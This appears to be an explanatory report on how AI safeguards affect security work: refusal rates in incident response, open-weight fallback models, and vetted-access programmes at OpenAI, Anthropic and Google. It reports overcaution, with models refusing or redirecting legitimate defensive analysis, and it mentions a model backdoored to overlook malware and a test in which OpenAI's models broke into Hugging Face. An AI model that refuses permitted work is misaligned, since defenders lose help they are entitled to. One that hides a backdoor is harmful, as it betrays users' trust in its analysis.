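Bianco uses the term "safety penalty" for the friction when safeguards meant to protect the public obstruct legitimate security work. He argues that most security teams can't afford to build or run a leading model, so they rent one and have to accept the provider's rules. When the model refuses to explain a piece of malware, an analyst has to do the work by hand. Attackers don't have this problem because they can choose an open-weight model that won't refuse their requests.

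Bianco accepts that hosted models used to be worth using despite their restrictions, because they were so much better than the alternatives. He thinks defenders increasingly put up with those restrictions without getting a better model in return, because the newest hosted models have tighter safeguards and open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning.

His remedy is what he calls operational sovereignty, meaning that the organisation using an AI system has the final say over what it may do. In a later Cisco Talos newsletter, *Sorry, I can't help with that*, he writes that he doesn't oppose guardrails but wants security teams to set their own and to be able to lift a particular one temporarily with proper authorisation. He also warns that an attacker might deliberately trigger refusals to slow an investigation.

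The argument is convincing for analysing evidence that already exists. Anyone who can run GLM-5.2 can use it to interpret an intruder's commands, so Fable's refusal to do the same protects very little. The argument is weaker for writing new attack code. A hosted model that can break into a hardened browser gives attackers a capability that may not yet be available in any open-weight model. The provider can't let each customer decide when to lift the restriction on that capability, because some customers will lie about who they are.

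The Hugging Face case is also an imperfect example of the attacker Bianco describes. The intruder was unrestricted because OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals and turned off the outer filters for a test. Ordinary criminals can't obtain OpenAI's unreleased models in that state. They can use open-weight models, but those are some months behind the best hosted ones, so the case doesn't show what a typical attacker can do without restrictions.

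### Measuring refusals before an incident

Bianco's first practical recommendation is that security teams measure how often their models refuse. Cisco Talos' *Choose your fighter* reports one such measurement. The researchers gave models from Anthropic and OpenAI 80,054 simulated log records from an imaginary company and asked them to judge whether the data was real or synthetic. Each full trial needed valid reports from four AI reviewers with different roles, such as threat hunter or network analyst. The researchers chose the task because it uses many of the tools and methods of a real investigation but can be scored.

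Fable's safeguards blocked 21 of 31 attempts in early testing, including all eight at the highest reasoning setting. Fable never completed a full trial, and the researchers dropped it from the comparison. The task was probably milder than Hugging Face's, because nobody asked the model to explain how an exploit worked.

Talos ran these tests from an account in Anthropic's vetting programme, but the earlier version of Anthropic's page describes the programme as covering Opus and Sonnet models, not Fable. The account's status may therefore not have loosened Fable's filters at all, so the tests may not show whether vetting helps. A team that assumes its approval applies to every model could make a serious mistake.

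The other results weaken the case against hosted models as a group. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed all five planned trials at each of its six reasoning settings, although the researchers allowed some retries after refusals. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had no refusals at its low and medium settings but five at its highest. A responder blocked by one hosted model might therefore do well to try another, or a lower reasoning setting, before giving up on hosted models. Cisco Talos tested no open-weight models, so the study doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 would have matched Sol.

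The results suggest that model quality matters for reading logs. On a scale where 100 was the right answer, Sol scored 96.25 at its most expensive setting, which cost about $55 per trial and took 34 minutes. The cheapest of the ten best configurations scored 58.25, cost 39 cents per trial and took about three minutes. A fallback model that never refuses requests but often misreads the evidence could also waste responders' time.

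Talos advises teams to run a set of representative cases several times, with the prompts and tools they would use in practice, and to record quality, cost, time, consistency and the share of usable answers. A small test can miss occasional refusals. If a model refuses 5% of requests at random, a team needs about 60 attempts to be 95% sure of seeing one. The cases should also include real malicious code, because tidy sample logs may not trigger the filters. Teams testing Fable should also count conversations handed to a weaker model, because the analyst then gets an answer from a model she didn't choose.

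### What a fallback model requires

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, published guidance after nearly 700 security chiefs met to discuss the incident. It recommends that organisations treat a vetted open-weight model like an incident-response retainer, a contract that arranges expert help in advance. It also advises them to confirm within a month that their fallback model can analyse malicious code, and to rehearse within a quarter an incident in which a model refuses forensic work.

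This advice is sensible for a bank but much harder for a small hospital to follow. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast. They take up 744 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, or 372 gigabytes if compressed to half a byte each, usually with some loss of quality. Data-centre graphics chips commonly have 80 gigabytes of memory, so the one-byte version needs at least ten chips and the compressed version at least five, not counting memory for the log. GLM-5.2 runs faster because it uses only some of its parameters for each word, but the machine still has to hold all of them in memory.

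Cheaper arrangements exist. A reader commenting on Hugging Face's disclosure wrote that four "sparks", presumably Nvidia's small desktop AI computers, were enough for forensic work with GLM-5.2. With 128 gigabytes of memory each, they could hold the compressed version, but they would run it much more slowly than data-centre chips. Another reader asked whether a model with 27 billion parameters would be enough. Such a model would fit on a good gaming card once compressed, but a team would have to test whether it could tell real damage from decoys across thousands of events.

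Organisations may find it harder to get people who can run a local model than to get the hardware. Someone has to install the model, connect it to the organisation's logs, build the agents that read them, check the results, and keep everything working through months when nobody needs it. Bianco points out that Hugging Face could switch quickly because hosting open-weight models is its business, and that most organisations couldn't. DeGrazia argues in *When Frontier Models Say No* that local models also save money when investigators have a lot of data, and avoid providers' rate limits. She teaches a course on using them for forensics, so she has a stake in the subject, but she advises against using only local models.

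An organisation that can't own the hardware may be able to rent it. Talos suggests that a team could run a model of its choice on rented cloud machines, or keep using a hosted model for most work and automatically send refused requests to a fallback it controls (Antipov, 2026, *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки*). Renting avoids buying chips that sit idle for most of the year, but the evidence leaves the organisation's premises, and the team has to be able to get machines at short notice. The team should also keep the fallback in a separate cloud account, because the intruder at Hugging Face stole cloud credentials.

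A third option is for organisations in the same sector to pay for a shared model. This is probably the most realistic choice for small hospitals, schools and local governments, which cannot afford the machines or staff on their own. Members would have to agree in advance who gets access and who goes first in a large incident. The order is important because one flaw in a widely used product can affect many members on the same day.

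### The dispute over Chinese models

GLM-5.2 is made by Z.ai, a Beijing company, and its use in the response drew attention at a time when many in Washington were worried about China's progress in AI. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, blamed American safeguards. Forlini reported that he saw no point in restricting American models on work that Chinese models do without trouble, and that he thought the restrictions only made the United States less competitive. Sacks also cited a claim that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that the claim came from one developer's account, not a known benchmark.

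Sacks has a good point about tasks a Chinese model already does well enough, as GLM-5.2 apparently did with Hugging Face's log. But his argument doesn't cover every task a Chinese model will attempt. If the American model is much better at building exploits, removing its limits gives attackers more help than they could get elsewhere.

Using a Chinese model for incident response raises two concerns. The first is that it could send secrets to China, which running it on an isolated machine prevents. Hugging Face says GLM-5.2 kept stolen credentials safer than a hosted American model would have. The second, which is harder to address, is that the model could give wrong answers. A developer could in principle train a model to overlook a particular group's malware, and users would struggle to detect this by inspecting the parameters or by testing samples that don't trigger the behaviour. There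 is no sign that GLM-5.2 does this, but a team investigating a suspected Chinese state intrusion would have good reason to check the model's conclusions with a second model or by hand.

Lasting dependence is less of a danger here because a security team that keeps the model on a separate machine for emergencies can replace it as soon as a better one appears. The team would have to test the new model.

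A government ban on Chinese models in sensitive infrastructure could remove the fallback from the organisations that most need one. A power company that had prepared GLM-5.2 would have to depend on hosted models again or find another open-weight model. Restrictions on American models can have a similar effect abroad. Scientific American warned that if Washington can withdraw the best American systems overnight, defenders in other countries may turn to weaker tools or Chinese ones.

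## How security researchers are vetted for less restricted models

A defender whose requests keep triggering filters can ask the provider for vetted access instead of running her own model. Users with vetted access get looser safeguards or a stronger model after the provider checks their identity and work. The provider can block these users less often because attackers should be rarer among them. OpenAI and Anthropic take applications, and Google runs a programme for governments and partners it trusts.

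The independent researcher with the crashing picture file is a hard case for all three. She has found flaws before but has no employer to vouch for her. To find out whether an attacker could use the crash to take control of a machine, she has to try to build an exploit.

### Applying to OpenAI

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, has had two tiers since August 2026, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue currently covers defensive work such as analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches, while Red covers authorised attacks on systems and advanced research into flaws. Only organisations can apply for Red, though some individuals may hold it as an exception. Individual researchers have to apply for Blue.

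According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, a researcher must have a paid plan and secure her account before the company will check her identity. She has to turn on a stricter login setting called Advanced Account Security and use a hardware security key, a small device that proves she is the one signing in. A login credential saved on her phone or in a password manager doesn't count. She must also be at least 18 and in a region the programme covers. If the check fails, she may get another attempt, but OpenAI's support staff can't override the result or tell her the reason for it.

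A company's administrator applies once for the whole organisation and may have to describe its security team, the work it wants to do and the account it will use. OpenAI then weighs the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion leaves a lot of room for judgement. A large contract doesn't guarantee approval.

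After approval, the standard filters still apply until an administrator turns on Daybreak for particular employees or projects and the user enables it for the request. The user's setting is off by default, so a hospital could spend weeks getting approval and still have its night-shift investigator hit the standard filters because nobody told her about the setting.

### What approval unlocks

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives two examples of how answers change with the level of access. The first prompt asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. The standard GPT-5.5 declined and offered a version scanner or detection rules instead. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. The second prompt asked the model to run the exploit against a live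 website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined, but the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool to do it and tested the tool on a local copy.

These examples suggest that the lower tier is enough to build a proof of concept for a known flaw, but it helps much less with harder work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits or bypassing a login. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and 2.0% with Blue access, which removed the outer filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only through Red, completed 95.0%.

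So removing the filters barely helped with these requests, because the model itself still refused. When a filter blocks a request first, no one sees how the model would have responded, so this result is consistent with the finding by Saebo and colleagues that filters and hand-offs produced nearly all the refusals they saw. A provider that wants vetted researchers to do advanced work may have to train a separate model for them.

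Blue no longer reduces refusals on OpenAI's newest models. It does so on GPT-6 Sol and some older models, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. Blue users can get reduced refusals on the earlier GPT-6 Astra only if their organisation has Red approval. An independent researcher must therefore choose between the strongest model with its full safeguards and an older one that refuses less. OpenAI says it is working to bring reduced refusals on Astra to Blue. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported in November that the company was extending early tests of this to more organisations and individuals.

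Some activities remain off limits in both tiers. In May, OpenAI said its safeguards would still block activities including stealing credentials, hiding in a network, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems. In one of its August examples, however, GPT-5.6-Cyber accepted a request to write a Mac program that reads a browser's protected cookies without the usual permission prompt. The boundary is less clear than OpenAI's list suggests, because thieves could use such a program as well as testers hired to imitate them.

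### Use that OpenAI can't see

OpenAI relies on monitoring to catch approved users who break the rules, so it is wary of arrangements that hide their activity. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it warned that it might limit access to permissive models for customers with zero data retention. It had the same concern about customers who reach its models through another company's platform, where OpenAI may not know who the user is or what the request is for.

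Under the current rules, approval for Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention, which a customer has to arrange separately. An organisation with zero data retention can use GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model, only after setting up an extra system called Private Safety Processing. The model identifiers that OpenAI lists for Daybreak on Amazon's cloud platform belong to the older GPT-5.6 generation.

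OpenAI also forbids customers to resell their access or build it into products for others. Security companies that want to do so need a separate partner agreement. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes the start of the partner programme in June, and by August the participants included CrowdStrike, Cisco and IBM. A small hospital may therefore benefit from Trusted Access through a product it buys, without applying itself.

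### From a pilot to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access in February 2026 as a pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Individuals could take an automated identity check to reduce the friction from the model's safeguards, while teams that needed a more permissive model had to request an invitation.

In April OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer requests and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. It said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear, objective criteria.

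The first members OpenAI named were mostly large companies. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists 17, including Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Nvidia and Oracle. OpenAI also announced grants for smaller security firms such as Trail of Bits and Semgrep. The list doesn't show who else was in the programme, since it wouldn't include individuals who passed the automated check.

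GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI said it was meant to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, but not much more capable. GPT-5.6-Cyber, released in August with the Blue and Red tiers, had extra training in finding flaws and building exploits. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of turning known flaws into exploits, but did worse on another that scored both the flaws a model found and its reports on them, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short. At this stage, vetted users still benefited mainly from fewer refusals.

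GPT-6 Cyber, announced on November 5, is different because it is also more capable. OpenAI says it outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks. Shao reports that researchers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox and to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Anyone with an ordinary account on an affected machine could use one of these Linux exploits to take full control of it. A July study using GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited fewer than a fifth as many Linux flaws.

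OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of Red customers and planned to extend it to all of them within weeks. Its current rules still require Red customers to get separate approval for the model. Customers must also send their requests from internet addresses they have registered in advance.

This departs sharply from OpenAI's promise in April not to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, although OpenAI said then that more permissive models would need tighter controls. The change is easier to justify than it would have been for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which mainly let vetted users avoid refusals, because a criminal could use GPT-6 Cyber to find hundreds of unpatched flaws.

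### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's programme also began with a single level of access, which covered its Opus and Sonnet models. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved within three hours. The newsletter guessed that Anthropic looked for public work tied to an organisation, such as published research, conference talks or credit for finding flaws.

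Others couldn't find out how to get access. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a developer of security apps complained that Claude Opus 4.8 refused most prompts. Anthropic had referred the developer back to Cursor. Cursor replied that it was still working on access and would offer it to enterprise teams first. Anthropic now lets other platforms send their users an enrolment link, but only some platforms support this.

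In October 2026 Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three tiers. Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and confirming flaws. Individuals can apply with a government identity document, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Red Team Access, which is open only to organisations, adds penetration testing and exploit development. Specialized Access is for the few teams that carry out high-risk tests on systems such as power grids or interbank transfers.

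All three tiers include Claude Mythos, so the independent researcher can use Anthropic's most capable models with looser safeguards. OpenAI's Blue tier doesn't yet offer her looser safeguards on OpenAI's strongest models. But only Anthropic's Red Team Access covers exploit development. Without it, she can confirm that her picture file crashes the library, but Claude may refuse to help her find out how serious the crash is.

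The evidence Anthropic requires for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. An established security firm needs one piece of evidence in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or recent credit for a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A firm without any such evidence must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with recognised certificates. It also needs public information about its services, plus a redacted contract, test report or client reference. A company's own red team must show that the company runs a serious security programme, that the testers are qualified and that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

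Anthropic and the US government jointly review each organisation for Specialized Access. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier partner-only release, move into this tier without fresh approval for current models.

Anthropic distinguishes more sharply than OpenAI between a company's own work and its work for clients. A consultant who investigates break-ins for other companies needs a second approval, which takes about a week, and her clients may see only finished work that her staff have reviewed. The wait is awkward for incident responders, who may first meet a client on the night of a break-in. They can avoid it by getting the service approved in advance.

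### Google's Fairwind Program

Google started its Fairwind Program in September 2026. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) presents it as limited access to Google's defensive tools for governments and trusted partners. A month later, Google offered a select group of members its new Argon model without cyber guardrails, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon also went to Fairwind members first.

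Access to Argon "without cyber guardrails" sounds less restricted than anything OpenAI or Anthropic offers, but the model may still refuse some requests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, if Google has removed only the outer filters. If Google has also trained Argon not to refuse, Google depends more heavily than its rivals on having chosen the right members.

### The programmes compared

The table compares the OpenAI and Anthropic programmes under the rules each company published in late 2026.

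| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Blue: individuals aged 18 or over, companies, governments. Red: companies only, with some exceptions | Defense: individuals and organisations. Red Team and Specialized: organisations only |
| Evidence required | Individuals: identity check and hardware key. Organisations: details of their team and planned work. No public list of accepted proofs | Defense: identity or business check and a description of the work. Red Team: also qualifications, accreditation or past work. Specialized: also permission to test critical systems |
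| Waiting time | Not public | Defense: two days. Red Team: two weeks, currently longer. Specialized: no target |
| Permitted work | Blue: malware analysis, incident response, checking flaws and patches. Red: authorised attack tests and advanced research into flaws | Defense: much the same as Blue. Red Team: penetration testing and exploit development. Specialized: high-risk tests of critical systems |
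| Data retention | Approval doesn't include zero retention | Required unless the organisation has an exemption |
| Revocation | Individuals lose access if their plan or account security no longer qualifies. OpenAI can also withdraw it for policy reasons | Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies |
| After a rejection | Sometimes another identity check. Support can't override the result | New application after seven days |
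| After a mistaken block | Report to customer support | Report through an escalation form |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers an independent appeal. Anthropic publishes the kinds of proof it accepts for Red Team Access, so a rejected firm has some idea of what to strengthen before it reapplies. OpenAI might not tell a rejected individual why it turned them down. One argument for some secrecy is that a detailed explanation would also help an impostor fix a false application, but that argument is much weaker for a company that OpenAI can identify with certainty.

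Neither programme's rules include figures on how many applicants the company rejects or how many approved users it later catches misusing a model. Without those figures, outsiders can compare the rules but not how well they separate defenders from attackers.

### Refusals after approval

Researchers have complained about the restrictions for most of the year. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* reports that both the guardrails and the vetted programmes hinder network defenders and people who study attacks. In June, the security researcher Matt Suiche said in *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) that Fable had treated a request for secure code as cybersecurity work and passed him to a weaker model. He suspected that the filter simply looked for certain words.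 Anthropic describes a more elaborate system, but for an ordinary programmer who gets the weaker model, the effect is much the same.

Approval often only reduces this problem. Anthropic warns members of every tier that they may still meet refusals and blocks on work their tier permits. In a September email, Anthropic (2026) advised an approved member to check first that the blocked request came from the right account and fell within the approval. If it did, the member could submit the details of the block for review.

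OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it reserved for some of its most thoroughly vetted users, completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in the August test. If a job has five such requests and each has an independent 57.3% chance of being answered, the researcher has about a 6% chance of finishing without a refusal. At GPT-5.6-Cyber's 95% completion rate, the chance is 77%. Real refusals probably cluster, so the odds for a particular job could be much better or worse.

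OpenAI acknowledged that researchers had met "persistent refusals" with the older model, and presented GPT-5.6-Cyber as the solution. Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps, which had early access, said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI chose that testimonial for its announcement, but the rise in the completion rate is also evidence of an improvement, which reached only Red users.

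OpenAI and Anthropic both let users appeal mistaken blocks, but their processes suit planned research better than emergencies. OpenAI asks for the exact error, the time and a redacted description of the task, and tells users not to send exploit targets or confidential data. These precautions are sensible, but they mean its staff must judge a disputed request without seeing much of it. Anthropic's email gives no deadline for its review.

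### Sharing unpublished flaws with a provider

A researcher who has found an unpatched flaw may also hesitate to work on it with a hosted model, because the provider may then hold a description of the flaw, and perhaps a working exploit, before the maintainer has heard of it. If thousands of researchers did this, the provider's records would become a very attractive target. Researchers would also have to trust the provider's staff. Anthropic's programme, for example, by default requires human review of requests that its automated monitoring flags.

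Large customers can reduce this exposure. Anthropic exempts some organisations from retention and plans to let eligible ones keep the data in cloud storage they control. Both options are for organisations, so independent researchers who join the programme have to accept retention.

She could instead use an open-weight model on her own machine, as Hugging Face did with its attack log, and the details of the flaw would stay there until she reported it. Such a model may be good enough to confirm a crash, but judging what an attacker could do with it is harder and benefits more from the strongest hosted models.

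### What an identity check can't establish

A passport can confirm an applicant's identity and a company register can confirm that a business exists, but neither shows how the applicant will use a model. In OpenAI's example of the live website, the prompt gave no evidence that the user owned the site or had permission to attack it. GPT-5.5-Cyber went ahead because OpenAI had already decided to trust that class of user. OpenAI relies on users' promises to stay within their authorisation and on monitoring to detect violations.

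Identity checks are likely to deter ordinary criminals more than the best-resourced attackers. A criminal who has to show a real passport can't easily open new accounts after losing the first, and investigators have a name to start from. With these checks in place, the spies who told Claude they worked for a security firm would also have needed convincing company records. A state intelligence service could probably produce those by setting up a real company or recruiting someone at an existing one.

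Anthropic also asks who will ultimately benefit from the work. In an earlier October version of its rules, it said it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass capabilities on. This addresses the problem of the exploit seller whose own credentials are in order. It also counts against firms with a lot of legitimate experience of offensive work, and Anthropic doesn't say how it weighs that experience against the risk that they will pass capabilities on.

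An organisation can be vetted without everyone who uses its account being vetted. On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user, including people who do no security work. Red Team Access is stricter. It allows at most 75 users, all from the team named in the application, and requires the organisation to attest that it runs background checks.

Identity checks don't address the risk that even an honest and competent user may not fully control what the model does. OpenAI's own staff were authorized to run the July test in which the company's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI accepts that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse, and urges Daybreak customers to run them in isolated environments and review risky actions before they happen. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model of that name as trained to stay within the scope that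 researchers set.

### Stolen accounts and faulty checks

A criminal who can't pass vetting may find it easier to steal a vetted user's account, so OpenAI and Anthropic have both tightened their login rules. OpenAI gave existing individual members until October 1 to register a hardware key. Anthropic already requires phishing-resistant logins for the higher tiers and will require them for Defense Access from December 15, 2026.

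Software that connects to a model often uses an API key, a long code that works like a password. Anthropic will stop accepting these keys for Defense Access after the December deadline. Until then, organisations with Defense Access may keep using them if they replace them every seven days. A thief who steals a key at a random moment has three and a half days on average before it stops working, which is long enough to search a codebase for flaws. OpenAI requires requests for GPT-6 Cyber to come from registered internet addresses. This should stop a thief who has only the key, but it won't stop one who has taken over a computer inside the customer's network.

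The companies also depend on customers to describe their own security honestly. Anthropic asks organisations to attest to most of the required controls, though its systems can enforce some directly, such as turning off API keys.

The checks can go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It apologised and invited the users to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would regain access. It hasn't said how many people lost access or whether the fault had let in anyone who should have been refused. Losing access is an annoyance for a researcher planning next month's work, but it could be more serious for someone relying on the account during a break-in.

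### Applicants without the right papers

O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that vetted access protects companies that can afford expensive compliance but gives little protection to the open-source projects they depend on. Independent maintainers then receive many reports of flaws that others find with the restricted models.

Access rules hinder independent researchers who need to build exploits more than they hinder open-source maintainers. Maintainers mostly need to confirm and repair flaws, which the lower tiers allow. Anthropic lets them apply for Defense Access as individuals, and OpenAI said in April that its free security scanning had reached more than 1,000 open-source projects. But an independent researcher credited with finding many flaws can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access in her own name, while a company may qualify with a single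 recent credit and the required security controls. If she registers a company, her old credits probably won't count, because the proof has to be in the firm's name. She also can't use the route for small firms while she works alone, because it requires two certified testers.

Researchers who want to stay anonymous can't join. Some have good reasons to hide their names, such as living in a country that prosecutes people for finding flaws.

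An applicant's location can also count against it, even if its paperwork is in order. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. This concern is reasonable if a government can demand a company's passwords, but the company can't resolve it by improving its security or obtaining more certificates. For Specialized Access, a foreign power company's testers must also pass a review that involves the US government. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible in the United States and abroad.

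## Models released only to chosen partners, and how long the head start lasts

In a partner-only release, the developer chooses which organisations may use a model, instead of vetting defenders who apply. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview this way in April 2026, in a scheme called Project Glasswing. It wanted to give the makers of important software a head start, meaning time to use the model before attackers gained equivalent abilities.

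### Why Anthropic held the model back

*Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) describes a draft blog post that Anthropic accidentally made public in March. In the draft, Anthropic called Mythos far ahead of other models at cyber tasks and predicted a wave of models that would exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond. At the April launch, Anthropic said it had no plans to release Mythos Preview generally. It first wanted safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs, and planned to test them on a less risky Opus model.

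In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought the restriction was reasonable, though he conceded that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. He believed the warning partly because people outside Anthropic had also noticed AI getting better at finding flaws. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, said that AI-written flaw reports used to be obviously wrong, but that about a month earlier maintainers had begun to receive good reports of real flaws. Most of those reports presumably came from models that anyone could use, so they are better evidence of AI's progress than of the need to withhold this model.

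### How Anthropic chose its partners

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In return, partners were to use the model for defensive work and share what they learned with the rest of the industry.

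On June 2 Anthropic announced about 150 more partners, bringing the total to roughly 200. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new partners come from more than 15 countries and include industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic looked for organisations whose code an attacker could use to cause a catastrophe, and estimated that for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

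Choosing large suppliers as partners is a sensible way to ration access, because one repair by a supplier protects all its customers. A small hospital would never qualify, but it benefits if the maker of its billing software does. The hospital still gets no help with mistakes in its own network or with a break-in that has already happened.

### One model under two names

In its June 2 announcement, Anthropic wrote that it did not yet have safeguards robust enough for a general release of such a model, and that it knew of no other developer that did. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Axios pointed out in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the company had gone from finding no safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months.

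Anthropic accepted that its filters would also block some harmless requests. According to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, with some of those filters lifted, as an upgrade to Mythos Preview. A US government order soon interrupted access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Until the split in June, only partners could use the model. Since then, everyone has been able to use it behind filters, so the partners' head start also depends on whether others can bypass those filters.

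Anthropic has gradually let more people use Mythos. In August it began offering the model's results without giving direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code through its Claude Security product, which lists flaws and suggests fixes. Security companies are also building the model into their own products. Customers of these products may receive a patch or an alert, but they can't tell the model to write an exploit.

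This works well for a company that wants its own code checked. It is less useful to an incident responder who needs to ask follow-up questions. It also doesn't remove the dual-use problem, because a description of a flaw in widely shared code would help an attacker too. Anthropic says the product is for code that customers own.

Anthropic opened Mythos to vetted applicants in October and released the current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists them at $8 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what partners paid for Mythos Preview once their credits ran out.

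### What the partners found

Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws after about a month, an average of about 200 each. Anthropic based the total on partners' own reports and published no list of the flaws, because details of unrepaired ones would put users at risk. It also gave no total for how many the partners had fixed.

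A few partners gave details. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's figure is more informative because it counts repairs that users received. The research group Epoch AI recorded a spike in severe flaws published by 21 large organisations, including several Glasswing partners. It attributes some of the rise to easier discovery, but its data can't separate the effect of Mythos from that of other models.

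Outsiders can check more of Anthropic's own work on open-source software. When Anthropic records a flaw, it publishes a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the details. Once it releases the details, anyone can use the hash to confirm that Anthropic wrote them before it published the hash.

By May the model had flagged 6,202 suspected flaws in open-source software that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic extrapolated that nearly 3,900 of the flagged flaws were that serious, which assumes that the unreviewed flaws were like the reviewed ones. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

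The table compares the counts Anthropic published in May with those from November for flaws of every severity in open-source software.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share has doubled, but the backlog has grown too. Between the two dates, maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month, while Anthropic's count of reported flaws rose by about 650 a month. At that rate of patching, clearing the 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch would take nearly four years. The backlog is probably smaller than that count, because some reports are false alarms and Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement. The outside firms have confirmed 6,009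 findings, but only 1,862 have gone to maintainers after such a review. Some of the rest duplicate known bugs, but Anthropic says many are real flaws that it hasn't had the capacity to report.

### The dispute over the number of fixes

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company, counts only 217 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared this count with Anthropic's figures and found that both numbers are correct. Anthropic marks 217 findings as "fixed" in its public ledger, while maintainers have released patches for 629, whether or not they answered the report. The larger figure is the better measure of repairs. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and patch quietly.

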